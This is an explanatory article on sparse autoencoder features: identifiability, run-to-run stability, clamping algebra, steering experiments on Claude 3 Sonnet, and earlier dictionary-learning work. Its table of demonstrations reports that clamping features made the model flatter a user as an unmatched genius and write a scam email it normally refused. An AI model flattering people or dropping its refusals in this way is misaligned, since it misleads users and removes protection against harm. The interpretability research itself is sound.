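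Mathematicians have worked out when a sparse description is unique, or identifiable. One classical condition uses the coherence μ of the dictionary, the largest cosine similarity, ignoring sign, between any two of its directions. A description with k active features is the only one that sparse if

k < ½ (1 + 1/μ)

If no two directions have a similarity above 0.1, the condition guarantees uniqueness for up to five active features. In the four-feature example, the two diagonal vectors have a similarity of 0.96, so the condition guarantees uniqueness for only one active feature.

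Realistic sparse autoencoders can't meet this condition. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained theirs on activations of 768 numbers, with 4,096 features, 40 of them active at a time. The coherence would have to be below 0.013, but 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions must include at least one pair with a similarity of about 0.033 or more. Descriptions may still be unique when the condition fails, because it is strict enough to cover every possible combination of features. But according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), high coherence is probably unavoidable in language models, whose features are correlated.

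Nelson and colleagues prove a result that covers only the combinations that actually occur. It requires:

- the autoencoder to rebuild activations accurately
- the features that occur together to behave almost as if they were at right angles, so that adding them roughly preserves length
- features to occur in varied combinations, with no two always active together
- the strengths of the active features to vary enough.

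Two autoencoders that meet these conditions must learn nearly the same features and activate them on the same inputs, though the features' order and signs may differ. If two properties always occur together, sparsity alone can't separate them, because a single feature for the pair would describe the data just as well.

### Same data, different features

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether ordinary sparse autoencoders learn the same features when only their random starting weights differ. They trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model, using the same text in the same order.

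They paired each feature in one autoencoder with one in the other, choosing the pairs to maximize the average cosine similarity. They did this once with the decoder vectors and once with the encoder vectors, which determine when a feature is active. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of features were shared, and 30% in a larger autoencoder with 131,000 features for a layer of Llama 3 8B.

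Comparing more runs only slowly reduced the share of features found in just one run. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical run still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap between runs, while larger autoencoders reduced it. The overlap was also higher with an older design that penalises the total strength of the active features than with TopK, which keeps only the k strongest.

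Features that appeared in more runs were easier to explain on average, but many unshared features also had clear meanings. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its closest available match in the other run was active on characters inside longer words, and the two had a similarity of only 0.10.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a sparse autoencoder is a useful way to divide up activations rather than a complete list of the features a model uses. Their results don't rule out such a list. If a model had far more features than the autoencoder could hold, different runs might each find a different part of the list. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that similar functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features.

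The instability matters less for steering than for explaining the model, because a decoder vector that produces the intended change is useful even if another run would not have found it. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) treat a sparse autoencoder as a collection, not necessarily complete, of linear probes without labels. Still, failing to find a feature for a property is weak evidence that the model lacks a direction for it, and retraining the autoencoder may not recover the feature used for steering.

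### Attempts to make features reproducible

Nelson and colleagues tried to make sparse autoencoders meet the conditions of their theorem by making three changes to the TopK design, one after another. First, they allowed negative strengths, since ordinary autoencoders often use two features for opposite directions. They then penalised dictionaries in which features active together were far from perpendicular. Finally, they let the encoder refine its answer over five steps. The table compares pairs of runs with different seeds. "Directions" is the average cosine similarity of matched decoder vectors. "Active features" is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either, for the same input.

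| Autoencoder | Artificial data: directions | Artificial data: active features | Pythia 160M: directions | Pythia 160M: active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| With negative strengths | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| With the penalty as well | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| With all three changes | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

On artificial data built from a known dictionary, all three changes together made the runs almost identical. On real activations, the same combination was slightly less stable than the ordinary design, even though it reconstructed the activations more accurately. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to difficulties in training. Another possibility is that real activations aren't sums of a fixed set of sparse features, so no dictionary fits them exactly.

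Pythia's directions were also more stable across runs than the choice of active features, so two runs can learn similar dictionaries and still represent the same input differently, as in the (1.4, 1.4) example. Stability did not clearly improve selective editing. In a test that removes one concept and checks whether others remain, the ordinary design scored 0.043 and the modified ones between 0.031 and 0.044.

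Other researchers also change the language model itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes training a language model further, together with its sparse autoencoder, while pushing the decoder vectors towards right angles with each other. This makes the sparse description of each activation unique. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) likewise discusses almost orthogonal features as a way to change one feature without disturbing others. Joint training, like β-VAE, shapes the model to provide separate controls, so the retrained model's features may not match the original's.

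Locatello and colleagues had also suggested getting the missing information from changes over time, because the order of observations can help separate factors that look alike in single pictures. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) applies this approach to language models. It draws on causal representation learning, which tries to recover the variables that cause the data and how those variables relate to each other.

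A feature that every training run recovers might still be useless for steering, just as a probe can find a direction that the network never uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that this can be true even of a feature that has a single clear meaning and helps reconstruct the activations.

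## What happens when a sparse feature is clamped?

Templeton and colleagues clamped their features one at a time, fixing each feature's strength, to see whether it affected what Claude 3 Sonnet wrote. Clamping uses both the encoder and the decoder of a sparse autoencoder.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Let x be the model's activation at one layer for one token, a list of D numbers. The encoder computes a strength for each of F features:

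f_i(x) = ReLU(w_i · x + a_i)

Here w_i is the encoder vector of feature i, a_i is a single number called its bias, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. If the bias is −2, the feature stays off until w_i · x exceeds 2. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

x̂ = b + f_1(x) d_1 + f_2(x) d_2 + … + f_F(x) d_F

The vector x̂ is the reconstruction, d_i is the decoder vector of feature i, scaled to length one, and b is a fixed vector that is part of every reconstruction. Training adjusts all these vectors and biases to minimise the average, over many activations, of

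‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f_1(x) + f_2(x) + … + f_F(x))

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, is a penalty on the total strength of the features, which pushes most strengths to exactly zero. Without a constraint on the length of the decoder vectors, the autoencoder could lower this penalty by halving every strength and doubling every decoder vector. Templeton and colleagues let the decoder vectors have any length but multiplied each strength in the penalty by the length of its vector, which gives the same loss as the one here.

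In the made-up layer, glasses add (2, 0) to an activation and a brightness of t adds t × (1, 1). A sparse autoencoder for this layer could have a glasses feature with encoder vector (1, −1) and decoder vector (1, 0), and a brightness feature with encoder vector (0, 1.41) and decoder vector (0.71, 0.71). A picture with glasses and a brightness of 1 has the activation (3, 1). If all biases are zero, the glasses feature has a strength of 2 and the brightness feature has a strength of 1.41, so the reconstruction is 2 × (1, 0) + 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) = (3, 1).

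Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest autoencoder, about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

Jørgensen and Hansen used Gemma Scope, a set of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. The penalty in these autoencoders counts the active features instead of adding up their strengths. Each feature also has a learned threshold. If the threshold is 1, an encoder value of 0.8 becomes zero and a value of 1.2 stays at 1.2.

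### Changing one term of the sum

If the later layers ran on the reconstruction x̂ instead of x, the model would lose whatever the autoencoder had missed, which could be as much as 35% of the variance. Templeton and colleagues avoided this by adding the missing part back. At every token, they did the following:

1. Run the model up to the middle layer and take the activation x.
2. Compute the strengths, the reconstruction x̂ and the error e = x − x̂.
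3. Replace the strength of the chosen feature k with a fixed value c and rebuild the activation, which gives x̂'.
4. Add the unchanged error e, and run the later layers on x' = x̂' + e.

Step 3 changes only one term of the decoder's sum, so x̂' = x̂ + (c − f_k(x)) d_k. Adding e = x − x̂ cancels the reconstruction:

x' = x + (c − f_k(x)) d_k

The other features, the vector b and the reconstruction error cancel, so the edit depends only on feature k's encoder vector, bias and decoder vector. Even if the autoencoder reconstructs activations poorly, clamping only adds a multiple of d_k to x.

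Templeton and colleagues expressed c as a multiple of the feature's highest strength on the autoencoder's training data. If that maximum is 4 and they clamp the feature at five times that, c = 20. A token where the feature's strength is 1.5 then receives 20 − 1.5 = 18.5 times d_k. The table gives the multiple for other cases.

| Strength before the edit | Clamp at 20 | Clamp at 0 | Clamp at −20 | Plain addition of 20 |
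|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | −20 | 20 |
| 1.5 | 18.5 | −1.5 | −21.5 | 20 |
| 4 | 16 | −4 | −24 | 20 |

Clamping a feature at 20 where it is off adds 20d_k, which is the edit h + αv with α = 20. With fewer than 300 features active out of millions, a typical feature is off on nearly every token. Where the feature is on, clamping still adds between 16d_k and 20d_k. If the clamp is set at ten times the feature's maximum activation, the change is at most 10% smaller than with plain addition. Since the two edits are almost the same at such strengths, clamping can hardly keep text coherent where plain addition of the same vector fails.

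Clamping a feature at zero changes only the tokens where it is active, while subtracting a fixed multiple of d_k would change every token.

Some later researchers steer without clamping the feature. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), for example, describes adding five times the feature's decoder vector to the activation of each generated token, regardless of the feature's current strength.

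### The same rule in a face generator

More than three years before the Claude 3 Sonnet experiments, Tan, Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Improving the Fairness of Deep Generative Models without Retraining*, used the same algebra on faces. They started from a boundary like those of Shen and colleagues, with a perpendicular vector n of length one, so that n · z is the signed distance of a latent code z from the boundary. They moved each code onto the boundary and then a chosen distance α away from it:

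z' = z − (n · z) n + αn = z + (α − n · z) n

This is the clamping formula with n · z in place of f_k(x) and n in place of d_k. Every edited code ends up at the same distance from the boundary, wherever it started.

Tan and colleagues wanted a face generator to produce equal numbers of faces with and without an attribute. They set the distance to a positive value for one group of codes and a negative value for the other. They then discarded codes whose faces a classifier put in the wrong group, and drew new codes from distributions fitted to the rest. For eyeglasses, their measure of imbalance, which is zero for an even split, fell from 0.246 to 0.0006. Part of that improvement came from discarding the failures, so the result doesn't show how reliable the distance rule is by itself.

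Both rules appear in a copy of Shen and colleagues' code on Hugging Face. Its editing function subtracts an ordinary latent code's current distance, then moves the code from a distance of −3 to 3, in ten steps by default. For StyleGAN codes that have a separate vector for each layer, the same function skips the subtraction and adds multiples of n.

#### Separate directions for measuring and editing

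Tan and colleagues used the classifier's normal, n, both to measure the attribute and to change it, whereas a sparse feature has an encoder vector for measuring and a decoder vector for editing. In the made-up layer, clamping the glasses feature to zero moves the picture at (3, 1) to (1, 1), which removes the glasses and keeps the brightness at 1. Setting the component along n to zero moves the picture to (2, 2), which also removes the glasses but raises the brightness to 2.

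A sparse feature can therefore detect a property as well as a classifier does without using the classifier's direction for the edit. Jørgensen and Hansen similarly describe the encoder as detecting and the decoder as generating, and they don't expect encoder vectors to represent concepts cleanly. Using separate directions to detect and edit a property doesn't require an autoencoder. A researcher could measure the property with a classifier and change it with a difference-in-means vector.

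Because the encoder and decoder vectors are separate, clamping a feature to c also doesn't guarantee that the encoder would output c after the edit. If the feature was on, running the encoder again gives c only if w_k · d_k = 1. With a single vector n, the new distance is always α, because n · n = 1.

#### The threshold

The boundary rule removes all variation along its direction n, while clamping preserves variation among the tokens on which the feature is off. If two latent codes lie at distances of −3 and −1 from the boundary and the target is 3, the rule moves them by 6 and 4, so they no longer differ along n. Two tokens with encoder values of −3 and −1 both have a feature strength of zero, so clamping moves them by the same amount and the difference between them remains.

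#### The scale

The numbers in a random latent code are independent and have a variance of 1, so the distance n · z has a standard deviation of 1 for every direction n. Researchers therefore know, without looking at any faces, that a range from −3 to 3 covers 99.7% of codes. A language model's activations have no such known distribution. Templeton and colleagues based their scale on each feature's highest observed activation, which depends on the sample of text and on its single most extreme token. "Five times the maximum" may therefore be a much larger step for one feature than for another, and they found that the multiple needed for an interesting result varied between features.

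Jørgensen and Hansen instead tried strengths from 100 to 575 and chose one for each feature. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) bases the scale on the average length of the activations being edited. This was about 1,577 in a Qwen model, where the coefficients ranged from −1,000 to 1,000, and 35 in a Llama model, where they ranged from −10 to 10. An average can also mislead, because activation lengths can differ between prompts and generated text. In the Qwen model, activations for generated tokens had an average length of only about 840, so a step of 1,000 was 119% of their average length but 63% of the average for prompts.

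### What clamping did to Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues first interpreted the Golden Gate Bridge feature only from the text that activated it. They then clamped it to ten times its maximum activation on a prompt where it was inactive, so the edit simply added the decoder vector scaled by that value. The model described itself as the bridge, which was evidence that the interpretation also applied to the feature's effect.

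One feature for errors in computer code was active on a misspelt variable name, "rihgt", in three programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in ordinary English. It was also active on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions, so it detected more than typing errors.

They then clamped it in both directions:

- At three times its maximum, on a correct program that added 1 and 2, the model predicted an error message instead of the answer.
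- At −5 times its maximum, on a program with the misspelt variable, the model predicted 3, the answer that the program would have given without the mistake.
- At the same negative setting, with the prompt extended to invite another line of code, the model rewrote the function without the mistake. Templeton and colleagues note that this result depended on the details of the prompt.

An encoder with a ReLU never produces a negative strength, so no text could put the feature at −5 times its maximum. Clamping the feature to that value moves the activation far in the direction opposite to the feature's.

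Another feature was active on the names of functions that add numbers. It was also active on a function that only called an adding function, but not when the called function multiplied instead. Templeton and colleagues gave the model a function that multiplied its two inputs and asked for the result with 1 and 2. It normally answered 2. With the addition feature clamped to five times its maximum, it answered 3 and explained that the function returned the sum of its inputs. This change to a step in the calculation is harder to explain as the model just using more words about addition.

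The table lists some of the other demonstrations.

| Feature | Multiple of maximum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transit infrastructure | 5 | The model mentioned a bridge when it otherwise would not have |
| Unsafe code | 5 | A short program gained a memory error |
| Sycophantic praise | 5 | The model called a user who claimed to have invented an old saying an unmatched genius |
| Scam emails | 10 | The model wrote a scam email that it normally refused to write |
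| Internal conflict | 2 | The model admitted that it could not forget a word, after normally claiming that it had |
| AI assistant | −2 | The model described itself as a person |

These experiments showed that single features could change many kinds of behaviour in a commercial language model, but they are individual examples, and Templeton and colleagues chose several of the features because their meanings were clear. They informally compared only seven features with vectors built from a few examples, and did not measure what else each edit changed. Some side effects were obvious. When they clamped a feature for hatred and slurs at 20 times its maximum, the text alternated between racist abuse and condemnation of it.

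### Why ordinary strengths were not enough

Templeton and colleagues typically had to clamp a feature to values outside its observed range to get interesting effects. They suspect this is because they changed one feature at a time, while related features normally become active together. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", for example, the most active feature was the one for the bridge itself. The next four were for the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the names of particular bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu.

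Suppose the later layers respond to movement along a direction u, and five related unit-length decoder vectors each have a component of 0.5 along u. Text that brings all five features to their maximum strength of 4 moves the activation by 5 × 4 × 0.5 = 10 along u. One feature has to be clamped at 20, five times its maximum, to move the activation as far along u. This also moves the activation by 17.3 at right angles to u, compared with 7.7 for the five features together if the parts of their vectors at right angles to u are also at right angles to one another.

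On this account, clamping a feature far above its maximum has the intended effect but causes more unrelated change than real text would. A difference-in-means vector built from text about the bridge would include all five features in roughly their natural proportions, but also anything else the examples had in common.

*Look Before You Steer* (2026) defines the strength a feature needs as the smallest coefficient that improves the target behaviour by a fixed amount. In a refusal example, a feature in a crowded region needed a much smaller coefficient than an isolated one. One possible explanation is that a step along the crowded feature's vector also moves the activation along related ones.

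The penalty on feature strengths may also contribute to the need to clamp features at five or ten times their recorded maximum, because it makes that maximum too low. If one feature is active with true strength s and recorded strength f, the loss is (s − f)² + λf, which is smallest when f = s − λ/2. Templeton and colleagues used λ = 5, so a true strength of 10 would be recorded as 7.5. They acknowledge this problem, known as shrinkage. But shrinkage subtracts a roughly fixed amount, so it could explain the need for such large multiples only in features whose recorded maximum is very small.

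### Why extreme strengths produce nonsense

Clamping a feature to around 100 times its maximum activation, in either direction, typically made the model produce nonsense, such as the same token repeated indefinitely. Templeton and colleagues therefore usually tried multiples between −10 and 10.

The length of the activation helps explain the limit. Anthropic scaled the activations so that their average squared length equaled the number of dimensions, D. It has not published D for Claude 3 Sonnet, but if D were 4,096, a typical activation would have a length of about 64. Adding 20 units at right angles to it, as in the example with a maximum of 4, gives a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.95 to the original. Clamping the same feature at 100 times its maximum adds 400 units, and the similarity falls to 0.16.

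Transformer layers normalise the activation (rescale it to a standard size) before using it, so a very large edit shrinks everything else in it. For example, adding 100 × (1, 0) to the perpendicular activations (3, 4) and (4, −3) and scaling the results to length one gives (0.999, 0.039) and (1.000, −0.029), which are almost the same vector.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that as α grows, a transformer's predictions come to depend only on the direction added, not on the prompt. They studied difference-in-means vectors, but the proof also applies to decoder vectors because it requires only that the edit add a nonzero vector at every token. If the prediction is the same after every token, a model that always picks the most likely next token will keep picking the same one, which matches the repetition in Claude 3 Sonnet.

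In a simplified model without normalisation, steering at a moderate strength α multiplies the probability of each token by e^(αM), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. M measures how much more common the token is in examples of the concept than in other examples. For example, if the next word could be "the", "fog" or "bridge", with M equal to 0, 1 and 2 respectively, steering multiplies their probabilities by 1, e^α and e^(2α) before rescaling.

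| α | the | fog | bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 74% | 20% | 6% |
| 3 | 13% | 27% | 60% |
| 5 | 0% | 6% | 94% |

As steering strength increases, the probability of "fog" rises and then falls, even though the word is related to the concept. Strong steering eventually leaves only the words with the highest M. At intermediate strengths, the concept is common and the vocabulary is still varied. This range depends on the prompt, so a single strength for every prompt will be too weak for some and too strong for others.

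Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the same rise and fall in experiments on eleven language models. They also measured how well the steered models predicted ordinary text. For small steps, the loss in accuracy grew roughly with the square of α. For very large steps, the loss levelled off, as expected once the predictions no longer depended on the prompt.

Repetition can also appear well before that limit. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) reports that constant steering with sparse features often led to repeated words or wrong answers on math problems, and proposes reducing the strength as the model generates more tokens. In face generators, large steps can change the person's identity and attributes other than the one being edited. In *Transforming the Latent Space of StyleGAN for Real Face Editing* (2021), moving a face far along the gender direction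 in StyleGAN's W space also changed the person's apparent race.

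## Were sparse dictionaries used for editing before?

In *Decoding The Thought Vector*, Goh (2016) edited faces by adding directions from a sparse dictionary to their latent codes, eight years before Templeton and colleagues clamped features in Claude 3 Sonnet. A sparse dictionary is a set of directions, often called atoms, chosen so that a sum of a few of them rebuilds each vector in a data set. Training a sparse autoencoder is one way to learn such a dictionary, but there are older methods.

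### Goh's faces and captions

Goh reasoned that if single directions have meanings, such as a smile, a whole latent code z may be nothing more than a sum of them:

z ≈ y₁d₁ + y₂d₂ + … + y_F d_F

Each d is an atom, and each y is the strength of its atom, which is usually zero. Goh also argued that such a code can hold more atoms than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues tested this idea, called superposition, six years later.

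To find the atoms, Goh used an algorithm called K-SVD, which needs no labels. It repeats two steps:

1. Keep the atoms fixed and find a description of each code that uses only a few of them.
2. Update the atoms one at a time. For each atom, take the codes that use it, subtract what the other atoms contribute, and replace the atom with the direction that best fits the remainder.

Goh found the descriptions with orthogonal matching pursuit, which picks atoms one by one. Suppose the atoms are a = (1, 0, 0), b = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and c = (0, 0, 1), and the code is (3, 4, 2). The code's dot products with the atoms are 3, 5 and 2, so the method picks b first, with a strength of 5. Subtracting 5b leaves (0, 0, 2), whose dot products with the atoms are 0, 0 and 2, so the method picks c next, with a strength of 2. The description is 5b + 2c. Atom a had a higher dot product with the original code than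 c did, but it is not needed because b already accounts for the overlap.

A sparse autoencoder has to compute the same answer in one step. Its encoder vector for a could be (1, −0.75, 0), which gives 3 − 3 = 0 for this code. This is faster but can be less accurate, because the encoder can't correct its output using what is left over.

Goh applied the method to two networks that other researchers had trained. One was a variational autoencoder for photographs of celebrities. Its atoms corresponded to head angle, lighting, facial hair, sunglasses, expressions, face shape and many kinds of forehead and hair. Adding an atom to the code of an existing face changed that attribute in the picture. As with clamping in Claude 3 Sonnet, the edit added a multiple of one direction, and a network with fixed weights then processed the result. Here that network was the decoder, which turned the edited code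 into a picture.

The other network, NeuralTalk2, captions photographs by converting each one into a vector and generating a sentence from that vector. For a photograph captioned "a woman is holding a cat in a kitchen", the main atoms were those Goh labelled "dog", "holding a cat", "woman and cake" and "woman at counter". Goh also combined atoms and read the resulting captions. One atom turned single objects into groups, but it also turned aeroplanes into knives, which Goh could not explain.

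Some combinations failed. Adding the atom for a statue to one for snowboarding produced "a statue of a man riding a horse". Goh suggests that the network's training data included no statues of snowboarders, so it produced something closer to what it had been trained on. Bau and colleagues later found a similar effect in their image generator, which did not produce a door when they tried to add one to the sky.

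Goh's evidence is a set of selected pictures and captions. They show that changing the strength of an atom learned without labels can change one recognisable property, but Goh did not measure how often this worked or what else changed.

### Adding a "female" factor to "king"

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning*, obtained a gender direction from word vectors without choosing a pair such as "man" and "woman". They learned 1,000 directions, which they called word factors, from 300-dimensional GloVe vectors. They minimised the same loss as Templeton and colleagues, apart from constants. Instead of an encoder, they used an optimisation of up to 500 steps to find the strength of each factor in each word.

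They named a factor by looking at the words on which it was strongest. For one factor these included "her", "queen", "actress" and "goddess", so they called it "female". They could not identify a meaning for somewhat under 10% of the factors. Other factors revealed meanings that few people would have looked for. For example, "king" contained a "bedding" factor in vectors trained on web pages, presumably because of king-size beds, but not in vectors trained only on Wikipedia.

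They then edited word vectors by adding or subtracting four times a factor, and looked up the nearest word.

| Edit | Nearest word |
|---|---|
| king + 4 × female | queen |
| good + 4 × superlative | best |
| hospital + 4 × vehicle | ambulance |
| unwise + 4 × negative prefix | prudent |
| soldier − 4 × military | man |
| kindle − 4 × book | ipad |

This was a direct edit with a sparse dictionary that had more directions than dimensions. But Zhang and colleagues published only eight examples, and looking up the nearest word hides errors, as it does in analogy tests. The factors had a length of one and the word vectors an average length of 7.2, so adding four times a factor to a typical word vector at right angles to it gives a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.87 to the original. "King" would therefore be a strong competitor to "queen" unless the search excluded it.

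The paper also reports better scores on analogy questions, which came from filtering the answers rather than from the edit. Zhang and colleagues first grouped factors that tended to be active on the same words. They then did the usual vector arithmetic and accepted an answer only if it scored high enough on the relevant group. For example, greece − athens + beijing gave "shanghai" instead of "china", and requiring a strong "country" factor could correct this error. Accuracy rose from 72.69% to 77.96% with GloVe vectors and from 74.42% to 75.86% with fastText vectors. It fell in only three of the 56 combinations of question category and word vectors.

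The comparison somewhat favors the filter, because plain arithmetic uses only three words, while the filter also requires the relation that the question concerns so that it can compare a candidate such as "queen" with the male words in the same category. The gain is evidence that the factors detect properties well, but it is little evidence about the effect of adding them to a vector.

### Dictionaries for reading only

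Other researchers learned sparse dictionaries but did not edit with them. In 2015, Manaal Faruqui and colleagues used sparse coding to turn word vectors into longer, mostly zero vectors, which they proposed using in place of the originals. SPINE, published in 2018 by Anant Subramanian and colleagues, did much the same with a sparse autoencoder. Its loss had two terms that encouraged sparsity, and its activations could not exceed 1. Both groups wanted coordinates that people could interpret.

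In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021), Yun, Chen and colleagues moved from word vectors to a transformer, learning a single dictionary for the activations of all 12 layers of Google's language model BERT. One of its directions was active on "left" when the word meant "departed". A classifier that used only this direction's strength at layer 4 identified whether "left" was a verb with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 96.5. A version of BERT trained to label parts of speech scored 96.3.

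Yun and colleagues also tested how changing the text affected the directions' strengths. One direction responded to strings of adjectives, with a strength of 9.5 on a review that called an album "full of exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun" songs. Replacing the adjectives with negative ones lowered the strength only to 8.2, so the direction was not mainly about praise. Replacing most of the original adjectives with a token for unknown words lowered it to 5.3, and an unrelated sentence gave 0. These tests show only how specifically the direction detects adjective strings, because nobody changed its strength and ran the rest of the model.

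Sources disagree about whether this dictionary had more directions than BERT's 768 dimensions. Yun and colleagues write that such dictionaries typically do, while Templeton and colleagues write that this one did not.

### Codebooks inside a language model

*Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) is closer to the experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet because it steered language models. It gave each attention head, a part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, a codebook of 10,000 vectors called codes. In the steering experiments, the codebook replaced the head's output with the sum of the 8 codes that had the highest cosine similarity to it. Each head in the paper's larger model outputs 64 numbers, so it had about 156 times as many codes as dimensions.

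A code is either on or off, whereas a sparse feature has a strength. Tamkin and colleagues present on-or-off codes as an advantage for steering because users don't have to try many values of α.

Tamkin and colleagues trained the whole network further so that it could work with the codebooks, which lowered its accuracy. With codebooks, a model with 410 million parameters predicted the next token of Wikipedia articles with 46.7% accuracy, compared with 50.5% without them. A model with 160 million parameters and no codebooks did about as well as the larger model with codebooks. When they trained only the codebooks and left the rest of the larger model alone, accuracy was about 30%. Codebook features resemble β-VAE more than a sparse autoencoder in that they change the model itself.

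Their most rigorous test used an artificial system with 100 states, each leading at random to one of ten others. Because they had built the system, they knew exactly what a successful edit should produce. They trained a small transformer to predict the system's sequences, with codebooks in both the attention heads and the feed-forward layers and with k = 1. The feed-forward layers had only 128 neurons each, but individual codes detected single states with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best neurons. When the researchers replaced the active codes in the feed-forward layers with codes for a different state, the model's predictions shifted almost entirely to those for the new state.

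For ordinary text, they looked for codes that were active on more than half the tokens of some passage, then identified each code's topic by reading other passages that activated it. They then switched these codes on at every token. In one version they replaced one of the eight codes in each chosen head with the topic code, and in the other they replaced all eight. The table gives the share of generated texts that mentioned the topic.

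| Topic | Unsteered | One code per head | All codes in each head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video game | 2.5% | 55.0% | 75.0% |
| Football | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| Movie | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90.0% |
| Song | 20.0% | 32.5% | 85.0% |

The difference between the last two columns suggests that the strength of the edit still mattered. Replacing one of the eight codes is a weaker edit than replacing all eight, and for songs it raised the share by only 12.5 percentage points.

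The topic often appeared only after many words, where it suited the story, which suggests that the rest of the model fitted the edit to its context. But Tamkin and colleagues identified topics with a simple classifier based on which words appeared, so these percentages do not measure whether the text stayed fluent or changed in other ways.

### How close were the precedents?

The table compares these works with the Claude 3 Sonnet experiments. A dictionary is overcomplete if it has more directions than the vectors have dimensions.

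| Work | Vectors | Sparse and overcomplete? | Used to edit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faruqui and colleagues, 2015 | Word vectors | Yes | No |
| Goh, 2016 | Latent codes for faces, vectors for captions | Sparse, and overcomplete in principle | Yes, with a decoder producing the result |
| SPINE, 2018 | Word vectors | Yes | No |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Word vectors | Yes, 1,000 directions for 300 dimensions | Yes, with a search for the nearest word |
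| Yun and colleagues, 2021 | BERT activations | Sparse, but sources disagree about overcompleteness | No, they changed only the text |
| Tamkin and colleagues, 2023 | Outputs of attention heads | Yes, 10,000 codes per head | Yes, in a retrained language model |
| Templeton and colleagues, 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet activations | Yes, up to 34 million features | Yes, with the model's weights unchanged |

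Goh's edit worked most like steering with sparse autoencoder features, since it added a dictionary atom to the internal state of an unmodified network, which then produced the output. The work on codebook features is closest in subject because its output was text from a language model.

### The argument over credit

Some interpretability researchers complain that SPINE and other early work received too little credit once sparse autoencoders became popular. This could mean that later researchers failed to cite the work, that they repeated its methods, or that they repeated its findings. A paper can be innocent of one of these and guilty of another. (A separate complaint, that the Claude experiments lacked strong baselines, concerns how well the features steer.)

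Templeton and colleagues mostly do credit earlier work, despite the criticism that they left out citations. In the current version of their paper, they cite Faruqui, Goh, SPINE, Zhang and Yun as earlier work on dictionaries, and say that many such papers anticipated current thinking about superposition. They also trace the modern idea of superposition to Goh and to work by Sanjeev Arora and colleagues on word senses. For steering, they cite the face-editing experiments of Radford, Upchurch and others.

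For steering with dictionary directions, the paper cites codebook features and two works from 2024, one by Samuel Marks and colleagues and one by Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda. It doesn't mention that Goh and Zhang had also used their dictionaries for editing. A reader who relied on this account would conclude that dictionaries were first used for steering in 2023. The complaint that this earlier work is overlooked may be fairer of the wider field, but one paper's citations can't settle that.

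The charge of repeating a method is much stronger. Bruno Olshausen and David Field introduced sparse dictionary learning in the 1990s to explain how neurons respond to natural images, and Olshausen later co-wrote both the Zhang and Yun papers. Jørgensen and Hansen attribute the sparse autoencoder to work by Andrew Ng in 2011. SPINE had already applied one to representations of language, Zhang and colleagues had minimised nearly the same loss, and Goh's edit uses the same algebra as clamping. Templeton and colleagues present their autoencoder as an instance of an existing family of methods and don't claim to have invented it. Their main contribution to the method was making it work at a much greater scale.

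Templeton and colleagues repeated an earlier finding if the finding is that a sparse direction learned without labels can change a model's output in a way that people can name. Goh had already shown this with faces, and Tamkin and colleagues had measured such changes in language models. The Golden Gate Bridge experiment is another example, in a much larger model. The first of the two differences that Templeton and colleagues claim, finding features without labels, separates their work from most earlier steering but not from the work of Goh or of Tamkin and colleagues.

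The more abstract results are harder to find in the earlier work. Tamkin and colleagues steered only the topic of ordinary text, and left sentiment, style and logical flow to future research. Neither Goh nor Zhang reported anything like the feature that made Claude 3 Sonnet treat a multiplying function as one that adds. Unlike most steering researchers, Templeton and colleagues wanted to check whether features had the effects suggested by the text that activated them, and did not set out to steer better than other methods.

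## Are sparse-feature edits more specific in language models?

Templeton and colleagues made one small comparison between sparse features and vectors built from labelled examples, although better steering was not their aim. They took seven features that had already steered Claude 3 Sonnet successfully, each of which they could find with one or two example texts. From such examples they also built a difference-in-means vector for each concept, using the activation at the last token of each text, and steered the model with it at various strengths.

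The vector steered about as well as the feature for gender bias and agreement, but only the feature produced useful changes for secrecy, sycophancy, code errors, self-improving AI and making methamphetamine.

The choice of concepts favoured the features, because the researchers tested only concepts whose features had already worked. They did not look for concepts where a vector worked and a feature failed. They also adjusted the strengths by hand and judged the results by reading them.

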